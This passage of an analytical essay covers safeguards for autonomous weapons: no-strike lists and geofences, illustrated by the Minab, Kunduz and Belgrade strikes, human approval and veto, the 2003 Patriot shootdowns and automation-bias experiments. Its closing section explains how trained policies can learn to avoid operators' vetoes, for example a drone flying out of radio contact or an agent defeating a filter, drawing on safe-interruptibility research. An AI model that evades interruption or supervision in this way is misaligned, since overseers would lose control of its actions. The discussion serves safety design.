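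Listing the school correctly would have raised another problem, because the school and the base stood in the same walled compound. In the illustrative figures for Arkin's ethical governor, a 500-pound bomb can hurt civilians about 610 metres away, and a Tomahawk's warhead weighs roughly twice as much. A no-fire area that kept all harmful effects away from the school would therefore have covered much or all of the base. Planners who still wanted to attack the base would have needed much smaller weapons, or a narrower zone that only prevented them from aiming at the school. With the narrower zone, a strike on the base could still have killed children in the schoolyard.

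### What the United States has acknowledged and changed

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. By late September 2026 the military had not officially accepted responsibility. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us," but in July he said that old intelligence or a US mistake might have caused it. An officer from outside Central Command submitted an investigation report in April, but Central Command has not published it. A US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and needed further examination. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

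According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion and found that a US Tomahawk was aimed at the school. The mission's finding and the preliminary US account disagree about blame, but both put the aim point on the school. A system that only checked whether the missile was heading for its assigned coordinates would have detected no error.

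Central Command has since changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, a summary of a Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

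These changes address the weakness that Minab exposed, but they don't create a hard constraint. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not remove targets by itself. It also cannot correct the military's official databases, so an analyst who finds a school has to get someone to change the entry. Until then, any weapon that takes its map from the database will load the old version.

### A hospital on the list

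The evidence about Kunduz is stronger, because US Central Command published a redacted version of its own investigation in April 2016. In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an AC-130, a gunship that circles a target and fires from its side, shelled a trauma hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). MSF counted 42 dead. Afghan forces had asked for an attack on their intelligence service's local headquarters, about 400 metres away, which Taliban fighters had seized.

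MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to US and Afghan officials days earlier, and the hospital was on the US no-strike list. But the gunship's crew did not have the list. They had taken off early and without the usual briefing because they believed troops were under fire, and a communications fault then kept the aircraft from receiving electronic messages.

The gunship's crew believed that someone had fired a missile at them, so they moved to a more distant orbit, where their targeting sensors were less accurate. When they entered the coordinates of the intelligence headquarters, the sensors pointed to an open field about 300 metres from it. The crew looked for a nearby building that matched the description relayed from Afghan troops and chose the hospital. The gunship later returned to its original orbit, where the same coordinates led to the correct building, but the crew kept the hospital,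 which fitted the description, as their target. The US ground commander who approved the attack could not see either building.

About a minute before firing, the crew sent their headquarters at Bagram air base the coordinates of the building they were about to attack, which was the hospital. Staff at Bagram had the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it. The shelling began at 2.08 a.m., and MSF telephoned at 2.20 to report it. The US commanders did not recognise the mistake until 2.37, after the gunship had stopped firing.

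An automatic check could have stopped this attack at Bagram or on the aircraft. Software at Bagram could have compared the crew's coordinates with the list in a fraction of a second, leaving most of a minute to radio the crew. Software on the aircraft could have compared the aim point with the hospital's outline and locked the guns. That software would have needed the list, so its designers would have had to keep the guns locked until someone loaded a current copy. On a rushed mission, that rule might have delayed help for troops who needed it.

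The onboard check would also have depended on the crew's position data. By the time they reported their target, the coordinates were accurate enough to match the hospital. Earlier, when the coordinates were off by about 300 metres, the same check could have placed the aim point in a field and allowed the shot. A buffer wide enough to cover that error would have helped, but with the 70 metres that the opening example allows for weapon effects, it would have been 370 metres, and the intelligence headquarters would have been barely outside it.

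The check might have worked even if the crew had been able to override it. They did not want to attack a hospital, and an alert naming the building would have shown them that it was one. The Minab alerts were less specific, showing that data was old but not what had changed. After Kunduz, US commanders required crews to load no-strike lists into designated aircraft systems before take-off, but this does not prevent the guns from firing on a listed site.

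### Which failures a fixed zone cures

The lists can fail in four ways, and a hard-coded zone helps with only two of them.

| What goes wrong | Example | What a hard-coded zone does |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody lists the site | Probably Minab | Leaves the site open to attack |
| The entry is out of date | The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | Protects the old location and leaves the new one open |
| The list does not reach the shooter | Kunduz | Prevents the attack, if the weapon cannot fire without a current list |
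| The shooter mistakes a listed site for another place | Kunduz | Blocks the shot, if the position data is accurate |

The target data was also wrong in the Belgrade strike. During the Kosovo war, the CIA misidentified the Chinese embassy as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. The embassy had moved in 1996, but US databases still placed it at its old address. A geofence based on those databases would have protected the embassy's former building. The New York Times reports that the CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress afterwards that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's staff was overstretched.

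Automatic enforcement still has an advantage, because software checks the target against its list before every shot, even at two in the morning when a crew is in a hurry. The staff at Bagram had both pieces of information they needed and failed to connect them, whereas a computer makes that comparison very reliably.

The value of this advantage depends on the quality of the list. Suppose that over a long war, planners propose 100 attacks on places that are really protected sites, and the list correctly includes 80 of them. Manual checkers miss 5 per cent of the matches, so 4 attacks on listed sites go ahead, as do all 20 on unlisted sites. Automatic checking reduces the total from 24 to 20. Keeping the manual check but halving the number of missing sites reduces it to 14 or 15, so improving the list helps more.

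If people overlook 30 per cent of the matches, the result is reversed, and automating the check prevents more attacks than halving the gaps in the list. Manual checking lets 44 attacks through. Automating it cuts this to 20, while halving the gaps cuts it only to 37. No army appears to publish its rate of overlooked matches or of gaps in its list, and neither rate can be estimated from the Minab and Kunduz strikes, because both are known for having gone badly wrong. Once an army automates the check, every remaining failure comes from the list or the position data.

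Keeping a list accurate takes constant work. Suppose a city has 200 protected sites and 3 per cent of them open, close or move each year. If nobody updates the list, 6 entries are wrong after one year and about 52 after ten, roughly the time between the school's separation from the base and the strike. In a city under bombardment, hospitals may move within days. A drone could be programmed not to fire unless its list was less than a day old, but the file's date would show only when someone last issued the list. Each entry needs the date a person last checked that site and the name of the person responsible for checking it again.

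An army could also make it easier to add a zone than to remove one, just as Arkin's governor makes it easier to cancel an attack than to force one. Any analyst who found signs of a school could create a temporary exclusion zone at once, but removing it would take two people and a recent image. The analyst who recognised the Minab school years before the war could then have blocked it as a target that same day. Some of these zones would be mistakes, and each mistake would protect a real military target until someone had time to review it.

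## Whether a human stopping point adds a real limit

When the map leaves out a school, an operator watching the drone's camera may still notice the children, but that helps only if the operator has the means and time to stop the attack. Unlike a no-fire zone, which limits where the weapon can strike, a human stopping point limits how an attack can proceed. Engineers can test it as strictly as they test a zone by cutting the radio link, telling the operator to stay silent or planting a false target, and recording whether the weapon fires.

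### Approval, veto and silence

An operator may have to approve each attack, may watch and veto attacks, or may approve only an area and a type of target before launch. The Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, offers the first two. In semi-automatic mode it will not fire until an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). The same crew can sit at the same screen in both modes, so counting the people present is little help in predicting how the weapon behaves when they do nothing.

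| What the person does | If nobody answers | If the link fails | What still limits the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each attack | Holds fire | Holds fire | The need for approval, and any fixed zones |
| Watches and can veto | Attacks | Attacks | Fixed zones, time limits and shot limits |
| Approves area and target type before launch | Attacks, since nobody is asked | Attacks, since it needs no link | Fixed zones, time limits and shot limits |

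Requiring approval for each attack is a hard constraint if a hand-coded check keeps the weapon locked until an authenticated approval message arrives, because nothing the network outputs can replace that message. If the operator can only veto attacks, an attack goes ahead whenever the link is down, the operator decides too late or the operator wrongly allows it.

Suppose the link to the drone works 95 per cent of the time, the operator decides in time in 80 per cent of cases, and 90 per cent of those decisions are right. If the drone proposes 100 wrong attacks, advance approval lets through 100 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 8, because only a mistaken "yes" releases the weapon. A veto stops 100 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 68, and lets through 32. If jamming leaves the link working only 20 per cent of the time, about 2 wrong attacks go ahead under approval and about 86 under a veto. But approval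 also prevents more correct attacks. With the same jamming, only 14 of 100 would go ahead, compared with 98 under a veto.

The check guarantees that somebody approved the attack, but that approval can be mistaken. People approved the target in Minab, for example. The software also has to tie each approval to one object, so that the approval does not carry over if the tracker switches to a nearby van. A designer could make the approval expire after ten seconds and apply only within 20 metres of an independently measured point on the ground.

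A veto becomes stricter if the drone holds fire whenever the link drops, but a working link does not show that anyone is watching. The designer could also require the operator to press a button every ten seconds to keep the weapon live. The weapon could not attack if the operator stopped pressing, so the veto would become a series of short approvals. Without such measures, a supervisor's presence does not change how the weapon works by default. For that reason, *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) counts a weapon as autonomous even if a supervisor can override it.

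If a human approves only the area and target type, no one can stop an individual attack, just as when a human has a veto but the data link fails. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed and tested a weapon of this kind, the LOCAAS, which could search 62 square miles (160 square kilometres) for missile launchers. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, a 2021 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas and longer missions. A data link would have let an operator step in, but it would have cost more and given an enemy something to attack.

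### The seconds left for judgement

The time an operator has to judge whether to veto an attack is the time from detection to impact, less the time taken up by everything else. Suppose a loitering munition attacks as soon as it recognises a target and flies at 50 metres per second. Sending the picture and returning the answer take three seconds, and the operator needs another five to look at the picture and read the label. The veto must also arrive at least three seconds before impact, because after that the munition can no longer steer clear. Together these take up 11 seconds, in which the munition flies 550 metres.

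| Range at recognition | Flight time | Transmission, reading and last seconds | Left for judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 6 s | 11 s | None |
| 1 km | 20 s | 11 s | 9 s |
| 2 km | 40 s | 11 s | 29 s |

In nine seconds an operator might notice that the "launcher" is a bus, but could hardly find out whether a clinic has moved into the building behind it, or weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. An operator supervising three munitions that attack together has even less time for each. At a range of one kilometre, subtracting the transmission time and the last three seconds leaves 14 seconds, or less than five per munition, which is not enough even to read the pictures.

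Requiring approval before the attack removes most of this time pressure, because the drone can circle while the operator decides. The operator's time is then limited only by the drone's battery and how long the launcher stays in place. A slow decision may let the launcher escape, or fire and kill people, but it does not itself cause the drone to attack.

Waiting is much harder for a crew defending against incoming missiles. A course presentation from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) gives a flight time of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile. If radar detects the missile a minute after launch and the crew must fire the interceptor a minute before impact, they have one or two minutes to classify the object, consult headquarters and decide.

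### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. The Patriot's computer had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, found the classification criteria much too broad. They were based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent towards its airfield matched them. The aircraft also failed to answer the battery's electronic friend-or-foe query, most likely because its transponder had lost power.

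The crew followed their rules of engagement. They had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off, not that the system fired without a human decision. The crew could have intervened, but they had little information except the classification they were supposed to check.

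Commanders then ordered the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no missile could leave until someone made a launcher ready. Holding fire was therefore the default, until one order removed it by accident. In early April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, an Army psychologist who later studied the shootdowns, the officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F-18.

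An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A better design would have kept "ready" and "fire" as separate commands in every mode.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and found that operators had learned to trust the software. That protocol would suit a heavy missile attack, but in the 30 days the board examined, the Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The Patriots shot down two coalition aircraft, which was about one in every 20,000 sorties but 18 per cent of their 11 engagements. Similarly, when the drone sweeps a town with many buses and few launchers, even a low error rate per bus can make buses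 a large share of what it strikes.

The board called for more operator control. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports on an Army briefing that recommended running the batteries manually instead of automatically. The board and the briefing also proposed safe return corridors or safe areas for friendly aircraft. A corridor where Patriots may not fire works like an exclusion zone in the air. It would protect an aircraft with a broken transponder as long as the pilot stayed inside, but it would also protect an enemy missile there.

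After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This was a real limit, because a unit that received no reply could no longer fire. Hawley writes that the rule effectively removed the Patriots from combat, since a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to obtain permission. No more such missiles came, so the risk the rule created was never tested.

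A veto also depends on long, uneventful monitoring, which people do badly. The general in charge of the Army's air defence centre described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The Army added lessons on questioning the system's classifications, but in 2017 Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

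People can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. If the software had required both a hostile classification and a person's approval before firing, the crew's mistake alone could not have caused the launch. The same rule would also prevent a ship from firing at an attacker that the machine mistook for an airliner.

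Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that friendly fire from a US aircraft brought down an American F-16 in December 2026, and that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down three American F-15Es in March. Toropin does not say whether automation played a part in either case, so neither adds much to the evidence from 2003.

### How often people follow wrong advice

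Accidents show that operators can trust a machine too much, but not how often they do. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. Each person did five practice rounds and then ten test rounds. In most test rounds, after giving an answer, they received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The algorithm or analyst was described either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

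Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Describing the algorithm as thoroughly tested raised the rate by only 1.7 percentage points, and harder rounds raised it by 3.5. When the advice came from AI, people who failed every practice round changed their answers over 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect practice scores. Some of the changes were corrections, so these figures measure influence rather than error.

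In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer themselves. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials in those rounds, including trials where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. Looking only at trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimated that the cadets followed it in 8.3 per cent of their answers and the comparison group in 18.2 per cent.

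They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust. The cadets did five easier rounds each, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 520 trials. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to count as rejections many trials where a cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

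The lower error rate among cadets is encouraging, but the study cannot show that military training caused it. The cadets were volunteers, knew more about AI and did better in practice, getting 77 per cent of answers right against the public's 52. They also answered a survey at a computer and faced no real missile threat.

The experiment's results are hard to apply to a drone operator for two reasons. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator typically sees a vehicle that the software has already labelled "launcher", which could make people rely on the software more. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiment measured only wrong actions, not failures to act. A missed veto is a failure to act, so the results apply more to approving attacks than to stopping them.

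Better recognition may weaken the human check. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose the recogniser's wrong proposals fall from 10 in 100 to 1 in 100, while the share that the operator catches falls from 80 per cent to 30 per cent. Wrong attacks fall from 2 to 0.7 per 100 proposals, so the weapon is safer. But the operator now stops only 0.3 wrong attacks per 100 proposals, down from 8, so nearly all the protection comes from the recogniser.

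An army could test its operators by planting false targets in exercises. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they approve fewer than one in 1,000 false targets, it would need to plant about 3,000 and see none approved. Operators who erred at the cadets' estimated rate would approve about 250 of them. Practice is unlikely ever to make a person as dependable as a coordinate check, but a person can recognise a school that is missing from the map.

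### Policies that learn to avoid a veto

A veto during training can change what a policy learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions lower the average reward for going out to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted the outdoor work done first.

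The same effect could teach a weapon's policy to avoid supervision. Suppose each shot is worth 80 points and the operator vetoes 30 per cent of them. Where the link works, a proposed shot earns 0.7 × 80 = 56 points on average. A drone that attacks by default when it loses the link can fly behind a ridge that blocks the radio and earn the full 80, less 10 for the detour. That leaves 70 points, so training favours flying behind the ridge. If the drone has the safer default of holding fire without a link, the detour earns −10 and training favours staying in contact.

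A widely repeated story from 2023 described a US Air Force drone that attacked its operator because vetoes lowered its score. The story came from a thought experiment about this incentive, not a real test.

A policy that holds fire by default can still learn to win approvals it should not get, for instance by filming a bus from an angle that makes it look like a launcher. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) cites an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a trained filter.

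Whether a policy responds to vetoes at all depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of each action in each situation. After every step they move the estimate towards one of these targets:

Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Here γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose the drone flies towards a launcher, where firing is worth 80, but 30 per cent of the time the operator forces it to hold, which is worth 0. If we ignore the discount, Q-learning values the approach at 80, as if there were no operator. Sarsa includes the forced holds in its average and values the approach at 56, so a drone trained with it may learn to take a route with fewer forced holds.

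Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it comes to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning meets this definition and that Sarsa does too after a small change. The Q-learning proof assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and a learner that keeps trying every action in all of them. The proof applies in the limit of endless training, so it does not cover a neural network trained on camera images for a few weeks.

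The proof also requires some interruptions to fail at random during training, with the failure rate shrinking towards zero. Otherwise, an operator who always stopped the drone at the same point would prevent it from learning what happens after that point. For a weapon, this means letting some vetoed attacks go ahead, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

Many popular training methods are not neutral about interruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a test in which an agent can press a button that disables its off-switch, and notes that policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible without modification. PPO, which trained the docking agents described earlier, is one of these methods. Langlois and Everitt show that methods that keep whichever policy scores highest also have an incentive to avoid interruption. Neutrality depends on whether the learner evaluates the action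 it would have chosen or the one the operator imposed. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) warns that interruptions in a swarm can also change the joint policy the group learns.

A policy that ignores vetoes keeps proposing the shots that draw them, as it can behind a safety filter. The operator may therefore have to refuse the same shot on every mission, with nine seconds to decide each time. Penalizing the policy for each veto would reduce these proposals, but if the drone attacks by default, the penalty would also reward flying behind the ridge, where vetoes can't reach it. Penalizing shots that the onboard geofence blocks is safer, because the geofence also works behind the ridge.

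The simplest solution is to train the policy without vetoes, freeze it, and then add the operator's veto. Orseau and Armstrong note that interruptions then cannot affect what the policy learns. The army also has to exclude vetoes when it updates the policy, because if it retrains on records of real missions, the data will include the operators' vetoes.
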